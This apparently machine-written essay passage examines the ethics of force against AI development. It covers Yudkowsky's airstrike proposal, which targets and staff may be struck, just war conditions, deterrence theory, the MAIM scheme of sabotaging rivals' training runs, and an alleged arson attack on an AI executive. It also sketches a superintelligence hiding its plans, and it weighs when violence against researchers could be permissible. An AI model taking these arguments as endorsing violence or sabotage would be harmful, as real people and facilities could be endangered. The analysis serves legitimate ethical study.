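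*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with absolute priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, against critics who say that anyone living in a risky world must give them up. The critics do seem right that an absolutist has to say how much evidence is enough. The casuists answer that it must be evidence about the particular person who would be shot. An attacker who shoots an engineer because most experts fear superintelligence lacks such evidence, just as a hunter who fires because the forest is full of deer lacks evidence about what he is shooting at.

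## Bombing a rogue data center

An attacker with good evidence about his target still has to decide what to hit and justify using force at all. Both questions arise for the airstrike that Yudkowsky proposed in TIME in 2023, in a passage that people often misquote.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

The essay called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips used for training. They would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, lower the cap as methods improve, and track every GPU sold. An airstrike would be a way to enforce this plan. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence shows "a country outside the agreement" is building a cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a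 rogue datacenter by airstrike."

Opponents have turned this into a call for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters", sometimes presenting those words as Yudkowsky's own, but neither phrase appears in his essay. "Bombing" is a fair description of an airstrike, but it omits his conditions that governments carry out the strike and do so to protect an international ban. "Nuking" is wrong, because he wants conventional weapons and supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The nuclear risk he asked allies to accept was that the country they struck might retaliate. An earlier podcast interview did encourage the confusion, because in it he imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons to enforce a limit on AI. He has since withdrawn the remark and apologised for it.

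Yudkowsky restated the proposal in April 2026. Under a draft treaty from his institute, countries would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centers and use them only under international supervision. He imagined that North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. In his view, diplomats should tell its government that the United States and China are terrified for their children's lives, and that they will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He wants governments to make such threats plainly because he thinks wars have started when a ruler misjudged what would provoke other countries, as Hitler did over Poland. He contrasts this lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, with private violence, which he condemns.

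Critics object that the proposal goes beyond enforcing a treaty, because the coalition would bomb data centers in countries that never signed one. Signatories can agree to inspections and penalties, but other countries have promised nothing. Yudkowsky concedes that most international agreements bind only their members and that his alliance would be doing something extraordinary. He replies that the plan could never work if every country had to join voluntarily. Some defenders add that a country might also face military action if it stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention and openly flouted it. But a state that builds germ weapons is preparing to attack people, while one that trains a large AI model may want only profit or prestige. The coalition therefore needs a justification that would hold even if no treaty existed.

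### Three targets and fifty deaths

Suppose for now that a government has the right to use force and is considering three strikes, each of which would delay a dangerous project by the same amount and kill 50 people. The verdicts below are inferences from the four conditions of double effect. None of the moralists discussed so far has judged the TIME proposal.

| Target | Who dies | What the deaths do for the plan | Verdict |
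|---|---|---|---|
| An empty data center | 50 patients of a hospital that relied on its servers | Nothing | Permissible if the reason is proportionate and the attacker could not have spared them |
| A staffed data center, hit to destroy its chips | 50 technicians and guards | Nothing | Permissible on the same terms |
| The building where the researchers sleep | 50 researchers | They stop the project | Forbidden if the researchers are innocent |

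Bombing an empty data center can still kill people elsewhere, such as patients at a hospital that keeps its records on the servers. Destroying the servers both ends the training run and causes the failure at the hospital, so the attacker doesn't use the patients' deaths to stop the training. But he could probably prevent those deaths by warning the hospital to move its records, and if he could prevent them and doesn't, the strike is wrong. This problem would be smaller if the facility only trained one large model.

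If the attacker strikes the staffed building only to destroy the chips, he would be content to learn that a fire drill had emptied it. His later conduct would show whether that was his only aim. If satellite pictures showed the chips burnt and the staff alive in the car park, he would have no reason to fire a second missile unless he also wanted to deprive the project of the staff's skills by killing them.

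He must also look for ways to destroy the chips without killing anyone. Yudkowsky's ultimatum to North Korea would give the staff time to leave, but the owner could use the same time to truck the chips away or fill the building with prisoners. Walzer's demand that attackers accept some loss or risk to spare civilians suggests that the coalition should usually give the warning anyway, for instance by watching the roads and striking later if it must. Disabling the machines through a cyberattack would be better still.

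Whether 50 deaths are proportionate depends heavily on what is happening in other countries. Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not reduce the eventual deaths by 5%, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. If he is right, destroying one data center while a hundred others keep training achieves very little. There is a much stronger reason for the same strike if it keeps a working global ban from collapsing. Even then, a copy of the dangerous model may survive on other machines.

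The attack on the researchers' housing is different because it fails if they are away. The planner needs them dead, or at least needs the missile to hit them. On the reading that answers the closeness problem, needing the missile to hit them is enough to make the attack direct killing.

The verdict would be the same if the housing block held only five researchers whom the project could not replace. Killing them would mean 45 fewer deaths than bombing the staffed building, yet the tradition would forbid it and might allow the bombing. A consequentialist will point out that the 45 extra people who die gain nothing from the attacker's purer intentions. A defender can reply that permitting the bombing is not recommending it, and that an attacker with these two options should look very hard for a third. But if there is no third option, and the delay is worth 50 lives, an absolutist has to accept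 that the government may choose only the strike that kills more people. This follows from the prohibition on direct killing, and people who find it intolerable have a good reason to reject the prohibition.

### Are the staff innocent?

The researchers' case changes if they are not innocent in the tradition's sense. Anscombe allowed a ruler to target people engaged in an objectively unjust proceeding that he has the right to make his concern. Because the injustice is objective, a researcher's sincere belief that her system is safe would not settle whether she is innocent, just as a soldier's sincere belief in his country's unjust war does not make it wrong for the other side to shoot at him.

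By Anscombe's test, the cleaners and cooks at a data center are innocent, like the farmers who feed an army. The technicians who replace failed chips are more like workers in an arms factory. She thought an attacker could bomb such a factory, but it doesn't follow that he may attack the workers in their homes. A guard who checks badges has attacked nobody. If inspectors arrive with lawful authority and he shoots at them, they may shoot back, but a missile would kill him before he could decide whether to resist.

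According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), international law in principle protects data center staff as civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. It is unsettled whether running a center that serves both an army and the public would count as taking a direct part.

The nearest precedent for attacking researchers is Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025, which targeted nuclear scientists. Lawyers disagree about whether this was lawful. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* explains that the Red Cross's guidance treats scientists' work as indirect participation in hostilities, which leaves them protected from attack, whereas the United States describes civilians in key posts in a weapons programme as "quasi-combatants". In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the lawyer Federica D'Alessandra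 argues that the scientists were lawful targets if Iran was pursuing a nuclear weapon and their work was essential to it. Articles of War's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* considers scientists who play a significant part in the rapid development of a nuclear weapon by a country already at war. Even the case for targeting scientists therefore assumes a war and a weapons programme, and a commercial AI laboratory in a country at peace may be involved in neither.

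Benanti calls building uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable", and AI researchers who knowingly expose everyone to a lethal risk may be committing a grave wrong. But the tradition doesn't allow people to kill them for that reason alone. A factory owner who knowingly poisons a river deserves arrest, and the police may shoot him only if he is threatening lives and nothing less forceful will stop him. The same rule might allow killing an engineer who is about to release a system that she knows will kill people, but not a researcher asleep in her flat.

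### The data centers struck in 2026

Until 2026 nobody had to ask how these rules apply to an actual raid on a data center. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the next day Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, perhaps by a drone that struck nearby. UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Egypt Independent, 2026) reports that by August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five, including the Amazon site in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but the city's government denied it (China Daily, 2026).

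Two of the raids resemble the invented strikes. In March a missile destroyed the digital security center of Bank Sepah in Tehran while the bank was paying military salaries, and state television reported that several employees died, according to American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*. In April a US-Israeli strike hit an AI center at Tehran's Sharif University of Technology that had spent two years training Persian-language models and served hundreds of companies. Nobody on campus died because classes were online. Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) quotes the university's president, Masoud Tajrishi, who believes the attackers wanted to keep Iran from mastering AI. Business Today's *Why Iran's Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) notes that Israeli officials reportedly linked the site to military research, though Israel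 has not published detailed evidence. If Tajrishi is right, the raid is the closest anyone has come to bombing a data center to halt AI development. Even so, the motive would be to weaken an enemy, since nobody involved has suggested that the Persian models might cause human extinction.

*Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, explains when a data center is a lawful target in war. It must make an effective contribution to military action, for example through its present or planned use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough. If in doubt, an attacker must presume that it is civilian. Iran broke this rule if its stated reason was true. State television said the Guard struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies, but an attacker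 has to know that role before attacking. After the July raid Iran gave a better reason, that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence, but this doesn't show that the Bahrain data center provided them.

Just Security found no public evidence of military use and so reached no final verdict. The arms researcher Boulanin went further in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), saying the Amazon sites were very likely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful. SMEX, a digital-rights group, holds that data centers should never be lawful targets, which would protect even one that was guiding missiles. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN (republished by Egypt Independent) that one building may hold both military and commercial data. In the American and Israeli view, the whole building is then a target.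 The Red Cross says attackers must weigh the harm to its civilian parts.

These rules pose a problem for the TIME proposal. Read literally, they would protect a rogue data center that trains a commercial model, even if the building were empty, because the data center contributes nothing to military action and preventing human extinction is not a military advantage under the definition. A coalition could argue that the model will become a weapon, but according to Just Security's analysis, such future use would have to be almost certain. The moral tradition is more flexible here, since Anscombe's test is whether a proceeding is unjust, and an unjust proceeding need not be military.

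### The conditions for using force

Choosing a permissible target doesn't give a government the right to attack. In paragraph 2309, the Catechism sets conditions for defence by military force, and all of them must hold at once:

- The damage that the aggressor inflicts on a nation or the community of nations must be "lasting, grave, and certain".
- All other means of ending it must have proved impractical or ineffective.
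- There must be serious prospects of success.
- The use of arms must not produce evils graver than the evil it is meant to remove.

Human extinction would be lasting and grave beyond comparison, but it is not certain. Even a forecaster who put the risk at 50% would think it may well never happen, and most estimates are far lower. Reading "certain" as the moral certainty that church courts require helps only a little, because a 50% risk leaves plenty of reasonable doubt.

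An advocate could answer that the danger is itself the damage. On this view, a government that imposes a 10% chance of death on everyone alive is already wronging them, and that wrong is certain. People resent a neighbour who stores explosives in his cellar, even if they never go off. But this argument would justify far too much. Every nuclear-armed state imposes some risk of catastrophe on the rest of the world, so any frightened country could claim that it had suffered certain damage and was entitled to bomb the missile silos. The Catechism's word "aggressor" also counts against this reading, since it suggests someone who is attacking.

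The requirement that Yudkowsky's version meets best is to try other means first, because the strike comes after a treaty, an offer to join and an ultimatum. The prospects of success depend on whether "success" means destroying the building, which is easy, or preventing superintelligence. The graver evils would include a war, possibly a nuclear one in the North Korean case. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would retaliate, since it would expect to suffer more than its opponent. The evils counted have to include the enemy's response, even though the enemy chooses it freely, because a responsible ruler foresees it.

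The Catechism leaves the judgement to those responsible for the common good, so a general or a rich donor may not make it. Does a coalition of governments have authority over a country outside it? The United Nations Charter prohibits force between states in Article 2(4) and preserves the right of self-defence against armed attack in Article 51. Force is also lawful if the Security Council authorises it, as Jadaliyya, a magazine sharply critical of the war on Iran, notes in arguing that neither ground covered that war.

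The Security Council is the best legal route for the TIME proposal, because it may act against a threat to peace before anyone has attacked. It would also answer the objection about countries that never signed, since nearly every state accepted its authority by joining the United Nations. The Council might authorise a strike on North Korea if the United States and China were as frightened as Yudkowsky hopes. But each of the five permanent members has a veto. Yudkowsky also imagined the allies destroying a large cluster in Russia when he explained the proposal in 2023, and Russia would veto that. The coalition would then have to act illegally or not at all. The older moral tradition did not require an international body's consent, so an illegal strike isn't automatically unjust. But a government that bypasses the Council has to rely on self-defence, which requires showing that somebody is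 attacking it.

### Preventive force and the Osirak precedent

Pre-emptive force is used to stop an attack that is about to begin, such as when an enemy has fuelled its bombers and given them targets, while preventive force is used against a danger that may arise later. The strike proposed in TIME is preventive, because the data center is still under construction or training a model, and its owners may never intend to hurt anyone.

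Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He argues that without the raid Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The raid closely resembles his proposal, since one state used conventional bombs on a facility in another to stop a technology it feared. It is weaker as a moral precedent, because the Security Council unanimously condemned it and historians still dispute whether it slowed Iraq's nuclear programme or drove its leaders to start a larger one in secret.

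Israel's campaign of June 2025 rested on similar reasoning. Its prime minister described the operation as rolling back a threat to Israel's survival, according to Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). President Trump boasted that month of having "obliterated" the Iranian nuclear programme. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, again citing a nuclear threat. This is evidence against the hope that one airstrike on a data center would be enough, especially as computers are easier to replace than enrichment plants.

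There is a serious argument for treating AI differently from nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon kills nobody until a government uses it, so other countries can wait for signs that the government intends to. According to Yudkowsky, a superintelligence would act on its own and might hide its plans until it was ready to kill everyone. If he is right, countries that waited for signs of an imminent attack would act too late.

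Any government can use this argument, though, and its force depends on a disputed theory of how future AI systems will behave. American companies train many of the most capable systems, so a Chinese general who believed Yudkowsky's theory could conclude that he should bomb data centers in Virginia. His reasoning would be as good as that of an American who wanted to bomb one in North Korea. A working treaty would help by applying one limit to everyone and giving inspectors a way to find out who had broken it. Without such a treaty, a rule allowing preventive strikes would make the great powers more dangerous to one another.

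### What Leo XIV changed

*Magnifica Humanitas*, which Leo XIV published in May 2026, bears on this question, although it does not discuss strikes on AI developers. In section 192 he writes that "just war" theory has too often served to justify any kind of war and "is now outdated", but he preserves the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Note 182, which CCJR (2026) reprints along with the section, quotes *Fratelli Tutti*, a 2020 encyclical by his predecessor, Francis. Francis recalls that the Catechism allows armed defence under rigorous conditions, but warns that people easily interpret this right too broadly and that some would then wrongly justify even "preventive" attacks.

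In section 198, on weapons that use AI, Leo says that AI can lower the threshold for violence, "transforming defense into threat prediction and thus reducing victims to data". He was not writing about Yudkowsky's airstrike, in which people attack an AI system and no algorithm chooses the target. But the worry applies by analogy, because a government that bombs a building on the basis of a forecast has also moved from defence to prediction.

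Readers disagree about how much section 192 changed. Daily Sabah's *Pope Leo declares 'just war' theory outdated in Vatican document* (2026) reported that Leo had "upended" a teaching in use since at least the fifth century. Winright, a moral theologian at Maynooth in Ireland, disagrees in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (2026). He argues that strict self-defence still means the conditions in paragraph 2309. He recalls the Jesuit John Courtney Murray's reply to people who abandoned just war theory after the Second World War, that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force because people break them. He also cites the philosopher Gregory Reichberg, who noticed that Leo keeps using the theory's criteria, including last resort, proportionality and the protection of non-combatants. The British theologian Anna Rowlands, who helped present the encyclical at the Vatican, says it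 "doesn't completely repudiate" the theory and places it within a wider effort to build peace.

Aleteia's *The pope says just war theory is over* (2026) has a more dramatic title but similarly concludes that Leo demands more of Augustine's moral seriousness and is not dismantling it. A critical essay, Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory*, asks which guidelines now apply if the old ones are outdated. Winright answers that question better than the press reports do, and note 182 supports his reading. There Leo quotes Francis's objection to acts of war that bring "evils and disorders graver than the evil to be eliminated", words Francis took from the last of the Catechism's just war conditions. It would be strange for Leo to rely on that test while abolishing it.

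If the conditions survive, the TIME proposal fails the requirement that the damage be certain, and if Leo has replaced them with something stricter, it is the kind of attack that he names as an abuse in his note. A Catholic who wanted to defend the airstrike would do better to start from an address by John Paul II in 2000, which Winright quotes. John Paul II said that when an unjust aggressor's attacks threaten to overwhelm a civilian population, and politics and non-violent defence have failed, it is legitimate and even obligatory to take steps to disarm the aggressor. Francis was more cautious in 2014, saying that it is right to stop an unjust aggressor and adding, "I don't say bomb".

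Suppose that an AI system in one country has begun shutting down hospitals and power grids in others, and that the first country's government refuses to turn it off. Because the attack is under way and the damage is certain, destroying the computers that run the system is defence in the strict sense. Bombing the data center would be permissible even with staff inside, if a warning had failed and the death toll was proportionate. This is much easier to justify than the case Yudkowsky had in mind, but the bombing may come too late. A system able to attack other countries could probably copy itself to computers elsewhere first, and destroying one building would then not stop it.

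## Threatening force to deter AI development

Yudkowsky wants governments to threaten airstrikes in the hope that they never have to carry them out. If North Korea, for example, believes the threat and shuts down its data center, nobody dies. Because a successful threat does far less harm than a strike, a government might think it may threaten actions that would be wrong to carry out.

Moralists from Abelard and Aquinas to Kant have assumed that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, calls this the wrongful-intentions principle. Most people think a would-be murderer who fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first is as bad as a murderer who succeeds. If he changes his mind, they think he has corrected a fault.

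Kavka applies the same reasoning to conditional intentions. Suppose a man decides to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again, but the neighbour stays polite. The man is about as bad as if he had been insulted and killed the neighbour. The conditional form of the principle is therefore that if an act would be wrong in certain circumstances, it is wrong to intend to do it should those circumstances arise. A sincere threat involves a conditional intention.

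The principle doesn't rule out every threat. A police officer who may shoot a gunman to save his hostages may also warn him that she will. But that doesn't excuse a government that sincerely threatens to do something forbidden.

### The threat to destroy cities

McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls the argument from conditional intention the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence. Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, gives a Catholic version of it:

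1. It is always wrong to choose to kill innocent people.
2. American policy includes a choice to kill millions of them if the Soviet Union attacks.
3. A choice to kill on a condition that others control is morally the same as an unconditional choice to kill.
4. So the policy is wrong, even if nobody ever fires a missile.

Grisez supports the claim about conditional choices with the example of a terrorist who will blow up himself and his hostages unless he gets what he demands. The terrorist hopes no one will die, but he is already a murderer in his will. The American threat covered, for example, 20 million Soviet citizens, many of them children or elderly.

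A defender of nuclear deterrence could say that the Pentagon aimed its missiles at military sites and would foresee but not intend the civilian deaths. Grisez answers that these deaths are part of the threatened harm that is supposed to deter the Soviet leaders, so they can't be a side effect. The threat depends on them in much the same way that the terror bomber's raid does.

*Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, 1987) develops the argument at book length and concludes that nuclear deterrence is unjustifiable. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought that a West without nuclear weapons might at best become as deferential to Moscow as Finland was, and at worst share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. They accepted this because they held that no consequence could justify an intention to kill the innocent.

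Some of their critics shared their dislike of the bomb. McMahan thinks there are strong moral arguments against deterrence but that the argument from conditional intention isn't one of them. Johnson, a historian of just war thinking, objects in his review *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance* that they confused two rules. In his view, the immunity of non-combatants in war grew out of historical and prudential considerations, but the command not to slay the innocent is absolute. If Johnson is right about the history, the immunity rule alone can't support an exceptionless ban. But the absolute command also covers a threat to kill small children, so his distinction does little to defend the threat against cities.

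### Kavka's paradox

Kavka describes a situation in which the wrongful-intentions principle seems to give the wrong answer. A nation faces a rival that may destroy it, and four things are true:

- The nation probably has to form a real intention to retaliate against innocent people, or the attack will come.
- The intention will very probably prevent the attack.
- The attack and the retaliation would each do enormous harm, in roughly equal amounts, or the retaliation would do less.
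- If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because it would kill millions of people for nothing.

Kavka argues that when so much is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected result. Forming a deterrent intention will probably save millions of lives, with only a small risk that anyone will act on it, so it is right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out. He thinks the wrongful-intentions principle is mistaken because it judges an intention only by the act intended. That usually works, since intentions mostly affect the world through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also affects the enemy, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens.

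He tries to make his argument acceptable to absolutists by limiting it to cases with at most a small risk of committing an inherently evil act. He admits that they can still avoid his conclusion by extending the prohibition to *intending* such an act. For Finnis and Grisez this isn't much of an extension, because they already think the wrong of killing lies in the killer's choice. The paradox should therefore trouble people who think killing is wrong mainly because of what happens to the victim.

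Kavka points out that his conclusion is hard to act on. A rational and morally good person knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so she can't sincerely intend to. Even if she makes a pledge, she has only tried to form the intention. To succeed, she would have to become less rational or less good. Saving millions of lives might be worth that, but it would leave the weapons under the control of someone prepared to kill millions of people to no purpose.

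### Could the threat be a bluff?

If deterrence only requires the enemy to believe the threat, a government could threaten to destroy cities while secretly resolving not to do it. Kavka thinks bluffing would often be promising, but less so for a large government, because its rival may learn of the bluff through leaks or spies.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez object to bluffing on moral grounds. A president may be bluffing, but the crews of missile submarines must really be ready to fire, or the deterrent doesn't exist. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of officials and voters who support the policy on its public terms. Grisez grants that a leader who secretly decided never to fire would deserve personal credit, but says the nation's public commitment would still be murderous. Augustine and Aquinas would also reject the bluff as a lie, though moralists who think an aggressor has no right to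 the truth need not reject it on that ground.

The New York Review of Books mentions another option, in which a country keeps its weapons but makes no threats, and the enemy's doubt about what it would do is enough to deter him. Grisez replies that this might have helped before the United States adopted an explicit threat, but that its supporters must now explain how to move from that policy to this one. His objection is weaker for AI, because governments could still choose to say nothing. Augustine permits concealing the truth by silence, which would cover a government that declined to say how it would respond to a rogue data center, provided it had not already decided to do something forbidden.

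### What popes and bishops have said

In June 1982, John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step toward progressive disarmament. Grisez, who quotes the message, argues that the Pope was speaking generally, not about the actual American arsenal. He also suggests that the Pope meant only that people of good will could judge deterrence acceptable until they saw that it was wrong. The first point is reasonable, but the second is strained, since a pope who says that something may be judged acceptable would normally be taken to accept it.

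The American bishops' 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace* accepted nuclear deterrence only as a way to prevent others from using nuclear weapons while governments worked toward disarmament, and rejected any intention to kill innocent people as part of it. These positions are consistent only if a nuclear deterrent is possible without that intention. The White House had assured the bishops that it did not target civilian populations "as such", an assurance that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez considered sophistry. Later that year the French bishops seemed to hold that the West had to threaten the Soviet Union with mass destruction but must never carry out the threat, which would make it a bluff.

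Francis went much further. In 2017 he condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their possession, and in Hiroshima in 2019 he called possession immoral. His position also counts against keeping the weapons without threatening to use them. Leo XIV still allows strict self-defence in *Magnifica Humanitas*, but this seems to leave no room for threatening to destroy cities. Nobel laureates and Catholic experts had already discussed nuclear weapons and AI together at a meeting in Rome in July 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*.

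### Threatening the chips

The popes and the philosophers of nuclear deterrence weren't judging threats against AI developers, so the verdicts below are inferences from their rules. A threat to destroy a data center with conventional weapons is much easier to defend than a nuclear threat against cities. The nuclear threat works by holding civilians hostage, but a threat against a data center can work through the developer's fear of losing its chips alone. If that threat fails, a government can still have a good reason to carry it out, because destroying the chips may prevent a catastrophe, whereas retaliating after a nuclear attack would save nobody. Kavka's paradox therefore doesn't arise here, since it requires conclusive reasons against doing what one has threatened.

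But the threat has to meet the same standard as the strike. If a preventive strike is wrong because the danger is too uncertain, then a sincere threat to carry one out is wrong too. A warning helps satisfy the requirement to try other means first, but it doesn't make the danger more certain.

A government also has to be careful about what makes its threat frightening. If it hopes engineers will resign for fear of being killed, their deaths are part of what it threatens, even if its missiles are aimed at machines, just as Soviet deaths were part of the threat in Grisez's argument. One test is whether the government would be content for everyone to know that the building would be empty when the missile arrived. If it would, it is threatening only the loss of the chips.

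A conditional intention should also include its limits. A government can reasonably summarize its policy as "We will destroy the cluster unless you shut it down", but it should not sincerely promise to strike whatever happens, because the owner might move a thousand prisoners inside.

### "Some risk of nuclear exchange"

In his TIME essay, Yudkowsky called for more than a threat to bomb data centers. He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. He meant the risk of nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike.

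Accepting a risk that the enemy will do wrong is not the same as intending it. The allies gain nothing from a nuclear attack on their own cities and would be glad if the data center's owner did not retaliate, so they would only be tolerating his retaliation, in the traditional sense that Grisez defends. They would still need a proportionate reason. If the airstrike brought a 1% chance of a war that killed a billion people, its expected toll would be 10 million deaths, and it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation.

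But the allies' retaliation would also be part of a nuclear "exchange". If they plan to answer a nuclear attack by destroying the enemy's cities, that destruction would be their own act, and nobody can tolerate his own wrongdoing in Grisez's sense. Such a threat may be what makes the airstrike look safe. Yudkowsky expects the fear of greater suffering to hold North Korea back, and if that means the destruction of its people, the conventional strike relies on the threat that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez condemned. The allies could avoid this by planning to retaliate only against missile sites and commanders, provided that they didn't also count on civilian deaths to frighten the enemy.

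Allies might also raise the risk of war, such as by putting their nuclear forces on alert, to frighten the other side into giving in. The danger to civilians would then be a means of pressure. The allies would be doing more than accepting a risk to civilians, though not quite intending to kill them, and they couldn't defend the danger as a side effect of destroying chips.

### A deterrence scheme for AI

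*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the most discussed plan for deterrence in this field, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter every state from trying.

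They deny that they are advocating attacks, and Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* accordingly presents much of their argument as a forecast that frightened governments will behave this way. Someone can forecast an attack without intending one, but a government that adopted the scheme as policy would have to intend one. The rules treat some of the steps it might threaten very differently from others.

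| Threatened step | What the rules imply |
|---|---|
| Spying on the rival's project | Allowed for a good enough reason, though Augustine would forbid the spies to lie |
| Extorting an insider so that she tampers with a model | Forbidden if the threat is to kill or injure her or her family, and probably forbidden otherwise as an attempt to coerce her conscience |
| Secretly hacking a training run to spoil it | Allowed for a proportionate reason, if the hackers take care that nobody relies on the damaged model |
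| Openly attacking the computers or their power supply by cyberattack | Allowed on similar terms, but deaths among other customers of a power plant count against it, and a blackout meant to kill them is forbidden |
| Hitting the data center with missiles | Allowed only if the attacker doesn't intend the staff's deaths, can't avoid them and has a reason weighty enough to justify them |
| Attacking things unrelated to AI | Forbidden if the target is a civilian population, and otherwise as hard to justify as any other act of war |

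All of these also need a government with the authority to act and a danger serious enough to justify force. But much of the ladder avoids the main objection to nuclear deterrence, which required each side's cities to remain exposed to attack. MAIM requires only each side's chips to remain exposed, and Hendrycks and colleagues even recommend building data centers far from cities so that an attack would spare civilians.

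In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas a state would sabotage an AI project before it could do harm. They compare such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Critics at RAND, an American research institute, had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive act and that a threat to stop it can be "proportionate and justifiable" self-defence.

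The argument works best against a government that plainly intends to subjugate others, since the Catholic tradition lets people stop an aggressor before he has won. But a rival may be building the same system out of fear that someone else will build it first, and the evidence may not distinguish its programme from ordinary research. The wrongful-intentions principle doesn't determine whether that rival is an aggressor, and under MAIM each government makes that judgment about its own rivals.

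### Red lines, false alarms and punishment

A state that threatens to strike if a rival crosses a line may strike by mistake if it cannot reliably tell whether the rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as a line, meaning AI systems that do AI research entirely on their own. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that the scheme lacks the clear red line that helped nuclear deterrence to work. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Algorithms also matter, and they are harder to monitor than chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that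 had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter, since no rival has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke the United States. They add that talks and inspections could make the lines clearer over time. Ambiguity may well deter, but the threatening government still needs a standard of evidence for judging when it would be right to act, even if it keeps its rival guessing about that standard.

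MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes a criticism with larger moral consequences. It distinguishes deterrence by denial, threatening to make the forbidden project fail, from deterrence by punishment, threatening to hurt the rival in some other way. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, and MIRI doubts that it would deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, because sabotage usually only causes delay. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The RAND critics also noticed that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if its rivals attacked, so it may as well carry on.

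Hendrycks and Khoja think the scheme can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. A determined rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions and could consider what they call "sober next steps". They don't say how far those steps might go. Their comparison with Iran is discouraging, since the strikes of June 2025 did not prevent another war.

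MIRI expects that an effective threat would have to include broader punishment, with a much higher risk of war. It instead proposes drawing the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which governments can detect and still prevent. This would sacrifice some of the benefits of advanced AI, but it would make denial more practical and reduce the need for other threats.

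*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. A rival might then put its chips too far underground for a conventional missile to reach. If a government responded by threatening the nearest city instead, it would have adopted the intention that Grisez condemned in 1982, and the aim of stopping an AI project would not excuse it.

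## Private attacks on AI developers

Airstrikes and deterrence are matters for governments. In April 2026, San Francisco prosecutors accused a private citizen of trying to kill an AI executive. The accused had warned of human extinction in his writings.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. According to the complaint, he reached the headquarters of the AI company run by the houses' owner at about 5 a.m. and hit its glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was injured. The complaint does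 not name the victims, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that they were the targets.

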